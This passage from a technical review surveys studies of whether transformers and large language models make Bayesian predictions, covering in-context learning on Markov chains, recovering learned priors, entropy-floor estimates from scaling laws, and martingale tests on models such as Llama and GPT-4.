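Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer an answer for Markov chains. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a list of K chains with ten states. All the networks began by predicting from the overall frequency of each state. What they learned next depended on K:

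- Below a lower threshold, the network learns to recognise the chains on its list, because the part of the network that memorises forms before the part that generalises.
- Between the thresholds, the network abruptly learns to estimate transition probabilities from the prompt, which works for any chain, but later replaces this method with memorising.
- Above an upper threshold, it keeps the general method indefinitely, because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many chains.

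The evidence for the upper threshold is indirect. The period of generalisation lengthened with K in a way that suggested it would become infinite at a finite K, and Gibson and colleagues present the threshold as a hypothesis. If capacity is the cause, larger networks should have higher thresholds. In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments, adding layers or width raised the small network's threshold, but adding width had no effect on the large network's.

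### Recovering the prior from a network's continuations

All these studies compare a network's predictions with those of two candidates, but predictors with different posteriors can make similar predictions. For example, one predictor might have a prior in which all coins are fair, and another a prior in which half the coins land heads with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. Both give the first flip a 0.5 probability of heads. However, long continuations sampled from the first contain about 50 per cent heads, while those from the second contain about 20 or 80 per cent.

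*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses this difference to recover the prior and posterior that a network has learned. Its method, predictive Monte Carlo, simulates many long continuations of a prompt from the network's own forecasts, as *TabMGP* does with TabPFN. For coin flips, it then calculates the share of heads in each finished sequence. If the forecasts define an exchangeable sequence, these shares approximate draws from the network's posterior over the coin's bias, or from its prior if the prompt is empty. For a network trained on coins with a uniform prior, the samples closely matched that prior. After 32 flips with 5 heads, they also matched the exact posterior, which has a mean of 6/34, or about 0.18.

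Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to urns, regression and Markov chains. For regression, they supplied random inputs, let the network generate the outputs, then fitted the coefficients by least squares. For Markov chains, they counted the transitions in each continuation. The table shows the results for networks trained on short lists of tasks.

| Problem | Training tasks | Posterior after a prompt from a listed task | Posterior after a prompt from a new task |
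|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 8 | matches the memorising predictor | similar match |
| Regression | 8 | matches the memorising predictor | matches neither predictor |
| Markov chains | 4 | matches, though less clearly | similar to the listed tasks |

In all three problems, the recovered prior resembled the list of training tasks, and the recovered posterior moved towards the generalising predictor as the list grew. At intermediate list lengths (32 tasks for urns and regression, 8 for Markov chains), the posterior approached the generalising posterior early in training and the memorising one later. For urns, changing the list length visibly changed the recovered posteriors but not the predictions at the same prompt length, so the method can detect differences that comparing predictions misses.

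The regression mismatch may arise because the network follows neither predictor when the prompt comes from a task outside its list. It may also arise because the network's forecasts are not close enough to exchangeable for the method to work, in which case the samples do not represent a posterior. Aswadi and colleagues do not know which explanation is right. Theory gives conditions under which the method is valid, but nobody has been able to verify them for a trained transformer. Attempts to check them on TabPFN were inconclusive because they needed too much computation.

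### Sources with shared structure

Feder and Urbanke's experiments return to sources drawn anew for every sequence, so the only target is the exact Bayesian predictor for the training mixture. Apart from the coins, their sources are Markov chains whose parts share some structure. A predictor that uses this structure can learn from far fewer tokens.

- In the paired source, each token stands for a pair of coordinates, and each coordinate follows its own chain with eight states. Two 8 × 8 tables of transition probabilities then describe a source with 64 tokens. In a harder version, the coordinates have two and eight states, and every sequence assigns the 16 labels to the pairs in a new random way.
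- In the shared-base source, all 64 tokens have underlying popularities that affect what follows every token. Seeing a token often in one context therefore makes it more likely in the others. In the uniform-base source, all the popularities are equal, so other contexts give no such help.
- In the pooled source, each sequence comes from one of three families: the paired source with fixed labels, the shared-base source or the uniform-base source. The network does not know which.

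A setting called depth controls how concentrated the transition probabilities are. To produce a row of depth L, a program draws L random probability vectors, multiplies them entry by entry and rescales the result. At higher depths, a few tokens get most of the probability.

The networks had between 117,000 and 25.8 million parameters. The table gives the largest difference in expected loss between a network and the exact predictor, in bits per token, at the prompt lengths tested.

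| Source | Two layers | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Paired, fixed labels | 0.124 | 0.049 (four layers) |
| Paired, hidden labels | 0.13 | 0.025 (eight layers) |
| Uniform base | 0.087 | 0.041 (four layers) |
| Shared base, first 64 tokens | 0.220 | 0.007 (eight layers) |
| Pooled, first 4 tokens | 0.020 | 0.008 (four layers) |

The hardest test used hidden labels, which can be assigned in about 259 million essentially different ways. The exact predictor averages over all of these. After 1,024 tokens, its regret was 0.038 bits. Two-layer networks had a regret of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs (0.124). Eight-layer networks reached 0.040 bits in both runs. Their gap from the exact predictor was largest at 256 tokens, when the prompt has narrowed down the possible labellings but not to a single one.

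These results show two causes of the remaining gap. Four times as much training reduced one two-layer network's gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, which suggests that the network was too small. Doubling the training of an eight-layer network cut its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits, so most of the earlier gap came from too little training.

The networks also used the shared structure only where it helped. When a token appears for the first time, the prompt has no examples of what follows it. On the shared-base source at depth 1, after 64 tokens, the exact predictor used the other contexts to beat a uniform forecast by 0.799 bits, and an eight-layer network beat it by 0.793. On the uniform-base source, the best forecast after a new token is uniform, and the network's forecast was within 0.0005 bits of it.

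To measure the value of token order, Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on the same shared-base sequences in shuffled order, so it could learn how common each token was but not what followed it. At depth 3, after 64 tokens, its loss was 0.263 bits higher than that of the network trained on ordered sequences. The corresponding difference between two Bayesian predictors was 0.262 bits. At depth 0, where order carries no information, the network trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse than the one trained on shuffled sequences.

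### Sharing the ideal predictor's mistakes

Many methods could produce good predictions on the training mixture. A stricter test is to change the source so that the exact Bayesian predictor fails, and check whether the network fails by the same amount.

For one such test, Feder and Urbanke used the paired source with fixed labels and randomly permuted its 64 labels. Both predictors still read each label as the pair it stood for in training. Call the current pair (U, V) and the next one (U′, V′). Under the permutation, U′ can depend on V as well as on U, but the Bayesian predictor considers only sources with two independent chains. With more data it converges to the best of these, the KL projection, and its regret approaches

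H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V)

where H(A | B) is the entropy of A given B. The first two terms are the loss of forecasting each coordinate from its own past. The last is the loss of a predictor that knows the source.

Suppose a source cycles through the pairs 00, 01, 11, 10. Each pair determines the next, so the last term is zero. But in either position, a digit is followed equally often by 0 and by 1. The predictor forecasts the two digits independently, so it has a loss of 1 bit on each, or 2 bits per token, however long the sequence runs, even though the sequence has no randomness.

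At depth 4, the formula gives an average lasting loss of 2.237 bits per token for the permuted sources. After 1,024 tokens, the measured regret was 2.299 bits for the exact predictor and 2.309 for the two-layer network. With the familiar labels, the network's regret was only 0.066 bits. At depth 1, the formula gives 0.966 bits, and the measured values were 1.039 and 1.040. The networks matched the exact predictor less closely earlier in the sequence. After 32 tokens at depth 4, the two-layer network's loss was 0.209 bits higher than the exact predictor's, and the loss of four-layer networks was about 0.062 bits higher.

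In another test, one or both coordinates switched to new transition probabilities after 256 tokens. The exact Bayesian predictor is built for sources that never change, so it keeps using the outdated counts. For independent coordinates, the KL divergence of the forecast from the truth is the sum of the two coordinates' divergences, so two changes should add exactly twice as much regret as one. At token 1,024 and depth 4, one change had raised the network's regret by 0.173 bits and two changes had raised it by 0.350, close to the predicted 0.345 (doubled before rounding). Any predictor that treats the two coordinates separately and alike would show this doubling. Stronger evidence that the network behaves like the Bayesian predictor is that their total regret after two changes was nearly the same, at 0.416 bits for the network and 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor.

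These results show that a network can reproduce the ideal predictor's mistakes as well as its successes. The mistakes follow from the prior, so a network that learns the training mixture better will not necessarily predict a different mixture more accurately.

In Feder and Urbanke's coin-flip experiments, the network stopped matching the exact predictor when the test data differed from its training data. They tested the network trained on biases of 0.2 and 0.8 on a coin with a bias of 0.4. The exact predictor settles on 0.2, with a lasting regret of 0.151 bits per flip, but after 256 flips the network's regret was 0.130. In another test, they switched from a 0.2 coin to a 0.8 coin after 128 flips. By then tails lead by about 77, so the exact predictor needs roughly another 128 flips before it favours the new coin. After 228 flips in total, the network's regret was 0.174 bits lower than the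 exact predictor's. After 256 flips it was slightly higher, at 0.598 bits against 0.569.

The network trained on uniform biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own exact predictor throughout these tests. One likely reason for the difference is that training on the two-coin box almost never includes a long run typical of one coin followed by a long run typical of the other, so the training loss hardly constrains forecasts for such sequences. With uniform biases, sequences with intermediate shares of heads are common.

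### A prior supplied in the prompt

A network's prior normally stays fixed once training ends. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer to take its prior from the prompt. The prompt begins with 20 example data sets, each from a different task drawn from the same prior, followed by the data set to be predicted. The prior varied during training, for example in the mean of the regression coefficients, so the network had to infer it from the examples.

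Zhu and colleagues compared the network with hierarchical Bayesian inference, which is given the same data and the family of priors, and uses lengthy random sampling to infer which prior applies. For linear regression with priors from the training range, the two were about equally close to a predictor given the true prior. Outside that range, the network did better when the final data set was small. They conjecture that the network could extrapolate to new priors, whereas the sampling method was restricted to the range it was given.

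A network could also mistakenly treat the example data sets as observations of the final task. To test for this, Zhu and colleagues kept the final data set fixed and changed only the examples. The forecasts were much closer to those of a Bayesian predictor with the correct prior than to those of one that pooled all the data.

Tests with heavy-tailed priors give further evidence that the networks and Bayesian inference make the same mistakes. The priors were Student's t distributions, whose tails become heavier as the degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. Networks trained only on the lightest tails still predicted well under somewhat heavier ones, but became inaccurate at ν = 1 and below, where the distribution has no mean. Adding heavier tails to the training mix extended this range, and with enough of them the network was nearly optimal under every prior tested. Hierarchical Bayesian inference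 restricted to the same mixes succeeded and failed on almost the same priors. Variational inference, a faster approximation, did not show this pattern and gained little from a wider mix, so the match was not simply a result of some priors being harder for every method.

On real data, the extra information could make predictions much worse. Zhu and colleagues predicted air temperatures from the climate data set ERA5, using two more data sets from the same region but other periods as the prior. When training covered the whole of 2019, these extra data sets improved the negative log-likelihood on test data from −2.02 to −2.33. (The value can be negative because temperature is continuous, so the model gives it a probability density.) When training covered only the first half of the year and testing covered the second half, they worsened it from −0.39 to 7.13. The score on validation data from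 the end of the training period had improved, so it did not reveal the problem. A version of the network that treated the extra data sets as an unordered collection deteriorated much less.

### Limits of scale

All these networks are tiny compared with language models, and Feder and Urbanke ran some of their smaller ones only once. For the hidden-label and shared-base sources, they increased the network's size and the amount of training and changed the learning-rate schedule at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the final improvement.

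They expect a wrong assumption to cause lasting loss in language models too, when the text is unlike the training data, however long the prompt is, but their experiments do not test this. The threshold results are even harder to apply to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, nobody knows how to divide a text corpus into tasks or count them. Without that count, the regression experiments cannot show whether a language model's training data is varied enough for it to generalise or whether the model still relies on a list of sources it has seen.

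## Estimates of the entropy floor from large training runs

A training run measures cross-entropy, which is the sum of the text's entropy and the model's divergence from it, but doesn't measure either part separately. A loss of 2 nats per token could be 1.9 nats of entropy and 0.1 of divergence, or 1.5 and 0.5. The loss on unseen text gives only an upper bound on the entropy, and the average entropy of the model's own predictions does not help because it tends to match the loss. Researchers therefore estimate the entropy floor either by having people predict text or by measuring the losses of many models and extrapolating.

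### Guessing and betting on letters

The guessing method dates from Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. Shannon had a person guess passages from a biography of Thomas Jefferson one letter at a time, counting the space as a 27th letter. The person guessed each letter until they got it right. When they knew about 100 preceding letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100.

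The list of guess numbers contains the same information as the text, because an identical guesser could use it to reconstruct every letter. If qᵢ is the share of letters found on guess i, then

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ entropy per letter ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose 80 per cent of letters take one guess, 10 per cent take two and 10 per cent take three. If every letter had chances of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy would be 0.92 bits per letter, the upper bound. The guess numbers would be the same if 70 per cent of letters were certain and the rest each had three equally likely candidates, but the entropy would then be 0.48 bits per letter, the lower bound.

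For English, the lower and upper bounds fell from 3.2 and 4.0 bits per letter with no context to 0.6 and 1.3 bits with about 100 letters of context. The lower bound is guaranteed only for an ideal guesser, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it holds for people too. Newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess.

More guesses cannot close the gap between the bounds, so Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guessing with betting at odds of 27 for 1. A bettor who puts a share b of their capital on the letter that occurs ends up with 27b times as much. If the starting capital is 1 and the capital after n letters is Sₙ, the entropy estimate is

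log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ Sₙ = −(1/n) Σ log₂ b

The right-hand side is the bettor's average log loss. It converges to the entropy only if the bettor knows the true probabilities, so a human bettor and a language model give the same kind of upper bound.

### How extrapolation works

The usual formula for extrapolation comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

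L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant E is the loss that remains when both grow without limit, which Hoffmann and colleagues say should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The term A/N^α is the approximation error, the extra loss that a perfectly trained network would still have because of its limited size. The term B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of examples for a limited number of steps, so it combines estimation and optimisation error.

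The estimate of E depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. Suppose data are unlimited and three models, each ten times larger than the last, have losses of 2.50, 2.20 and 2.05 nats. The improvement halves at each step, so all further improvements add up to 0.15 nats and E is 1.90. If the last loss were 2.04 or 2.06, E would be 1.86 or 1.94. An error of 0.01 in the last loss therefore changes the estimate by about 0.04.

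*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) works out a case in which the constant term equals the entropy. A program estimates the probabilities of V outcomes from their frequencies in D independent samples. Its expected loss is approximately the entropy plus (V − 1)/(2D) nats, ignoring the small chance that some outcome never appears in the sample. With 27 letters and 1,000 samples, the extra loss is 0.013 nats. The loss has no capacity term because the program can represent any distribution over the letters. The exponent on D, β, is 1. For language models, β is much smaller and nobody knows the entropy.

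### Fits from 2020 to 2024

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a constant plus a power law to the losses of models of images, video and mathematics problems. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data and the power law as the KL divergence. This assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could model the data exactly.

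"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling" gave its most reliable estimate for images shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels, with an entropy of about 602 nats per image. Models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats of that value, so the estimate needed little extrapolation. For images of 32 × 32 pixels, the fit implied that reducing the divergence to 1 nat would take about 10²³ times as much computation as for the 8 × 8 images. For language, the paper used a power law with no constant term and stated that a meaningful estimate of the entropy was not yet possible.

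Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models with up to 16 billion parameters and estimated E at 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the results of 240 of these runs from the colours in a published chart and estimated E at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that their original fit was off because the optimisation program had stopped too early. The table applies both fits to Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

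| Term | 2022 fit, nats per token | 2024 refit, nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Limited capacity, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Limited data and training, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |

The refit changes the predicted loss by less than 3 per cent but lowers the estimated divergence by 31 per cent, from 0.227 to 0.157 nats.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

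*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, 0.317 nats per byte for English web pages collected in August 2026. It uses recent pages to reduce the chance that the models had trained on them, since a model's loss on memorised text can be below the text's entropy.

They grouped models of similar size into ensembles and measured how much the loss fell when they averaged the members' predictions. This reduction, the spread, measures how much the members disagree. They then fitted the members' average loss as

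E + A/N^α + c/N^γ

where the last term is the spread, fitted separately beforehand. Five series of models shared one value of E but had their own values for the other coefficients. The formula has no term for training data, so any loss from limited data that is the same at every model size becomes part of E.

Values of E between 0.260 and 0.352 fitted almost equally well. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues cut the range off at 0.334 because the floor cannot be higher than a model's loss, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, an open-weight Chinese model, had that loss on the same pages. At the best-fitting floor, about 5 per cent of that model's loss is divergence. Across the remaining range, the share is between zero and 22 per cent.

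The choice of formula can affect the estimated floor more than noise in the measurements does. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on program code. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gave E = 0.219 nats per token, while Farseer, a more flexible formula whose exponents change with model size, gave a limit of zero. Both fitted the losses to within about 1 per cent on average. With unlimited data, they predict losses of 0.23 and 0.18 respectively for the largest model in the fit, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

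Farseer also predicted three larger runs better, with errors of 0.1 to 1.0 per cent compared with 1.7 to 3.5 per cent. Luo and colleagues suggest that there may be no limit to improvement. But an entropy of exactly zero is hard to believe, because programmers choose names and comments freely. More likely, the formula predicts somewhat larger models well but has the wrong limit.

### From nats per token to bits per byte

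Loss per token depends on token length. On the August 2026 pages, Pythia's tokeniser produced 92,160 tokens from 432,878 bytes, or 4.70 bytes per token. The estimated floor of 0.317 nats per byte is therefore 1.49 nats per token for Pythia. Dividing by ln 2 (0.693) gives 2.15 bits per token, and dividing that by 4.70 gives 0.458 bits per byte.

| Tokeniser | Bytes per token | Same floor in nats per token |
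|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 4.70 | 1.49 |
| Qwen | 4.79 | 1.52 |
| Delphi | 4.92 | 1.56 |

If Chinchilla's tokens also averaged 4.70 bytes, the refitted constant of 1.82 nats per token would equal 0.56 bits per byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved a lower figure, 0.48 bits per byte, on the August pages, but the two figures don't conflict because they are for different text.

### Context length

The entropy of the next token depends on how much earlier text the predictor can use, so each maximum context length has its own floor. Hoffmann and colleagues include a maximum sequence length in their definition. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the training loss also averages over positions, including early ones with little context. In the box of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the entropy per flip is 0.952 bits for sequences of two flips and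 approaches 0.722 bits as the sequences get longer.

Shannon took the guessing results as a sign that the entropy levels off after about 100 letters. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated the game with four language models. With 100 characters of context, their losses on web text were within Shannon's bounds, but the losses kept falling up to about 10,000 characters. Current models can therefore have losses below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits without contradicting it. Losses on poetry were higher and seemed to level off.

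Scheibner and colleagues consider two explanations for the continuing fall. Characters may depend directly on others thousands of characters earlier, in which case the entropy per character might tend to zero, as Hilberg had conjectured. Alternatively, each text may have a hidden property that the model estimates more precisely as it reads. The loss would then settle at the entropy that remains once the property is known, which they put at less than half a bit per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) similarly attributes the slow fall at long contexts mainly to uncertainty about the grammar behind the text.

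The measurements do not show which of these explanations is correct. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly, so the observed trend may not continue at greater lengths. According to *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026), one earlier extrapolation had to assume a limit of zero, so it could not test that assumption.

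### Corpus and data mixture

The entropy of English also varies with the kind of text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured Chinchilla's loss on different parts of the Pile, a large text collection, and found 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub, 0.667 on web pages and 1.026 on chat logs. On a mixture of half code and half web pages, the loss would be about 0.50, so a developer can lower it just by adding code. The entropy also changes with the mixture, so a good estimate of E should change with it.

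Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B on two collections of web pages, the August pages and C4, which dates from 2019. Its loss was 0.395 nats per byte on the August pages and 0.479 on C4, a difference larger than the range of their floor estimate. They used a floor of 0.593 bits per byte for educational web pages with 512 bytes of context, compared with 0.458 for the August pages with up to 1,024 tokens of context. Kimi-K2-Base had a lower loss than DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base on the educational pages but a higher one on the August pages, so the model that gives the tightest upper bound depends on the text and the context.

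### Is the constant the entropy?

Researchers still commonly describe E as the entropy of natural text, as *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) does. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* equates the irreducible term with the conditional entropy of the next token. The lowest loss that any predictor could achieve does equal this entropy, but a fitted constant equals it only if the models approach the true distribution as they grow and the curve keeps its shape far beyond the measured range.

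If every model in a series makes the same error regardless of size, the constant E will be too high. For the earlier coin that usually switches sides, extrapolating from models that treat the tosses as independent would give E = 1 bit, although the entropy is 0.469 bits. Averaging several models does not remove shared errors either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged three Delphi models with 9.7 billion parameters each, which lowered the loss from 0.446 to 0.435 nats per byte, but the best model they tested reached 0.334. Extrapolation can account for the part of this shared error that shrinks as models grow, but it counts the rest as entropy.

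Henighan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems that each have one correct answer and computed the loss only on the answer, so the entropy is zero. Yet on problems harder than those in training, the fitted constant was 0.28 nats per token when they varied model size and 0.14 when they varied computation. The constant here includes the models' failure to generalise.

The fitted constant can also be too low, because the loss may level off sooner than the formula predicts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula predicted losses less accurately the further it extrapolated to larger amounts of computation, and E is the formula's prediction for unlimited computation. The case for treating the constant as entropy is therefore much better for 8 × 8 images, where the largest models nearly reached the floor,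 than for language. For the August pages, the measured upper bound of 0.48 bits per byte is more reliable than the fitted floor of 0.46.

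## Tests of Bayesian behaviour in large language models

Researchers usually cannot compare a large language model with exact Bayesian forecasts, as they can with small networks, because nobody knows the sources or the prior behind a corpus of web text. If the model disagrees with a Bayesian predictor that has a uniform prior, the model may be wrong, or it may match one with another prior. Many researchers therefore test properties that Bayesian forecasts should have under any prior.

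### The martingale property

One such property is the martingale property, which means that the expected future forecast equals the present one. For the box of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, the first forecast of heads is 0.5. After one flip, the forecast is equally likely to become 0.68 or 0.32, which average 0.5.

For exchangeable data, the property follows in two steps. Let x be the flips so far and y the next flip. Then

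P(next is heads | x) = P(next but one is heads | x) = Σ_y P(y | x) × P(next but one is heads | x, y)

The first equality holds because swapping the next two flips does not change the probability of the sequence. The second is the chain rule, and its right-hand side is the average of the forecasts the predictor will make one flip later. Every autoregressive model satisfies the second equality, so a violation means that the first has failed and that the model's distribution over the items is not exchangeable.

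### Sampled continuations

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters each, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They put a list of observations in the prompt, sampled many continuations and calculated three statistics:

- The first compares the average value of items early and late in the continuations.
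- The second compares the relation between neighbouring items with the relation between distant ones. In the box of coins, two flips both land heads with probability 0.34, whether they are next to each other or 50 flips apart.
- The third measures how much estimates of the source differ between continuations. This spread reflects uncertainty about the source, and should shrink roughly as 1/√n with n observations.

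The same procedure applied to an exact Bayesian predictor gave the range of values to expect from chance.

The models received 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Most results fell within the expected range when the models continued the sequence for 25 flips, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Violations were more frequent in continuations of 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test with 100 numbers from a Gaussian. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on lists that described in words whether each patient had a symptom and a disease. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on coin flips shrank too slowly as the prompt grew, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

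Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, but they do not treat every deviation as evidence for that conclusion. A model with a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the task at each item has a 22 per cent chance of having abandoned it after 25 items and a 63 per cent chance after 100. The failures on short continuations are therefore stronger evidence than those on long ones.

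### Coin flips and forgetting

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Across 50 wordings of the prompt, every model gave heads the higher probability before any flips were shown. When the prompt stated the coin's bias, models without instruction tuning generally still gave heads 60 to 80 per cent, whatever the stated bias. Including example flips in the prompt worked better. Three flips brought the forecasts much closer to the true bias, although 100 did not close the gap completely.

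To study the updates, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 50 flips with a bias of 0.75 followed by 50 with a bias of 0.25. They described each model's forecast as α / (α + β), where α and β are running counts of heads and tails. Each flip multiplies both counts by a factor γ, then adds 1 to the count for the side that came up. With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule for a coin with a fixed bias.

The best-fitting values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. For Llama 3.1 8B, γ was 0.88, so the sum of the two counts levels off at 1/(1 − 0.88), or about 8. Its forecasts therefore depend on the equivalent of about 8 flips, while those of the model with the lowest γ depend on fewer than 2. At the end of the sequence, a Bayesian predictor for a fixed coin would forecast about 0.5, while the formula with γ = 0.88 gives about 0.25.

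Gupta and colleagues call this Bayesian updating with a slight discount and attribute most errors to poor priors. For a fixed coin, however, the discount is large. The forecasts look more like those of a Bayesian predictor for a coin whose bias can change, and the coin's bias did change in this experiment. Either a prior that allows for change or a faulty update could produce the same fit.

### Text is not exchangeable

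An ideal predictor of text need not have the martingale property, because the order of text usually matters. The earlier coin, which switches sides with probability 0.9, shows why. After a head, the correct forecast of heads is 0.1 for the next toss and 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82 for the one after, so a perfect predictor of this coin fails the martingale test. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) treats exchangeability, or the slightly weaker condition behind the martingale property, as a requirement for any Bayesian model, which is too strict for a model of text.

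A list of coin flips on the web may come from a fair coin, a changing process or someone's imagination, and it may end at any point. A Bayesian reader of the corpus would consider these possibilities and could reasonably give recent flips more weight. The violations that Falck and colleagues found and the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found are therefore compatible with Bayesian prediction of text. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, cites evidence that prompts encouraging exchangeability can reduce some violations, as one would expect if the violations arise partly from how models interpret the prompt.

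The violations do refute a narrower claim, that these models treat a list in the prompt as independent draws from one hidden source. This matters to users such as the drug company that Falck and colleagues imagine, which has results for 50 of 100 patients and uses a language model to simulate the rest. The order of the patients is irrelevant by design, but the model's forecast for a patient could depend on when the company simulates that patient. The finding that base models ignored a stated bias also still holds, since it does not depend on exchangeability.

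### Averaging over orderings

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, ask how much order dependence costs in log loss. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.68, and a model gives 0.60 or 0.76 depending on the order of the same examples. The average of its forecasts is exactly right, but using a single order costs 0.022 bits on average. In general,

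average over orders of KL(b‖q_order) = KL(b‖q_average) + cost of using a single order

where b is the Bayesian forecast. The last term is never negative.

The tests used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. With a small share of a uniform forecast mixed into the models' probabilities, the divergence from the Bayesian forecast after 256 coin flips was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 bits for the larger. For sequences of four symbols, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of the examples lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's loss by only 0.0023 nats compared with a typical single order.

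These results show that a model can violate exchangeability and still have a low loss, but they are weaker evidence that its average forecast is Bayesian. The equation holds for any model, and after 256 flips almost every sensible method gives the same forecast. Shorter prompts are more informative. With four flips, the smaller model's average forecast was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the observed frequencies, by 0.134 bits. But the observed frequencies are a weak baseline, because they give zero probability to a side that has not yet appeared. Laplace's rule of succession, which is also Bayesian, fitted about as well as the chosen Bayesian predictor.

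Averaging is also wrong when the order of the examples matters. Chlon and colleagues changed the position information in a Qwen model so that it no longer marked which example came first. In the coin task, the variation between orders fell by a factor of 21 and the log loss rose only from 0.62 to 0.64. But in a task where the first example had a special role, the loss rose from 0.12 to 0.66.

### Repeated answers to one question

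Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions instead of artificial data. They told instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B models to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, with each answer added to the context for the next. In the main example, where a Llama model answered a commonsense question, the average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled.

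Kim and colleagues tried two ways to remove the drift. The first was to ask the question several times in separate conversations and put the answers, called "seed answers", into the prompt. The second was to train the model further with a loss that pulls its forecast for an early answer towards its own forecast for a later one. Both reduced the drift, and combining them worked best.

Probabilities that had settled could still be poor. The table gives the Llama model's results on CommonsenseQA. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

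| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78% | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers | 50% | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.197 |
| Extra training, five seeds | 77% | 0.067 |

Seeds restored the accuracy but made calibration worse on this test. Only the extra training improved calibration. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian prediction. A steady average forecast is an even weaker condition. In a long sequence from the switching coin, the average forecast of heads is 0.5 at every position, although the individual forecasts violate the property, so they also measured drift from particular histories.

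The experiment shows that violations can be temporary, but this doesn't establish that the settled probabilities were the model's real beliefs all along, because repeating an answer adds no evidence about the question. That the extra training succeeded isn't evidence about pretraining either, because the added loss directly rewards the martingale property.

### Prompts unlike the training data

Long lists of random numbers are a tiny part of a web corpus, and requests to answer one question dozens of times are probably rarer still, so errors on either barely raise the training loss. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the theorem by Xie and colleagues does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language, so it offers no guarantee on these tasks either. Success or failure on artificial lists is therefore weak evidence about a model's forecasts of ordinary text.

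*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) used text closer to ordinary writing. In one example, a speaker names a favourite author, Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and mentions a taste for social observers. The researchers measured the probability of each author with and without the remark before it, and the probability of the remark after each author. By Bayes' rule, the odds of Austen over Shakespeare after the remark should equal the odds without it, multiplied by the ratio of the remark's probability after Austen to its probability after Shakespeare.

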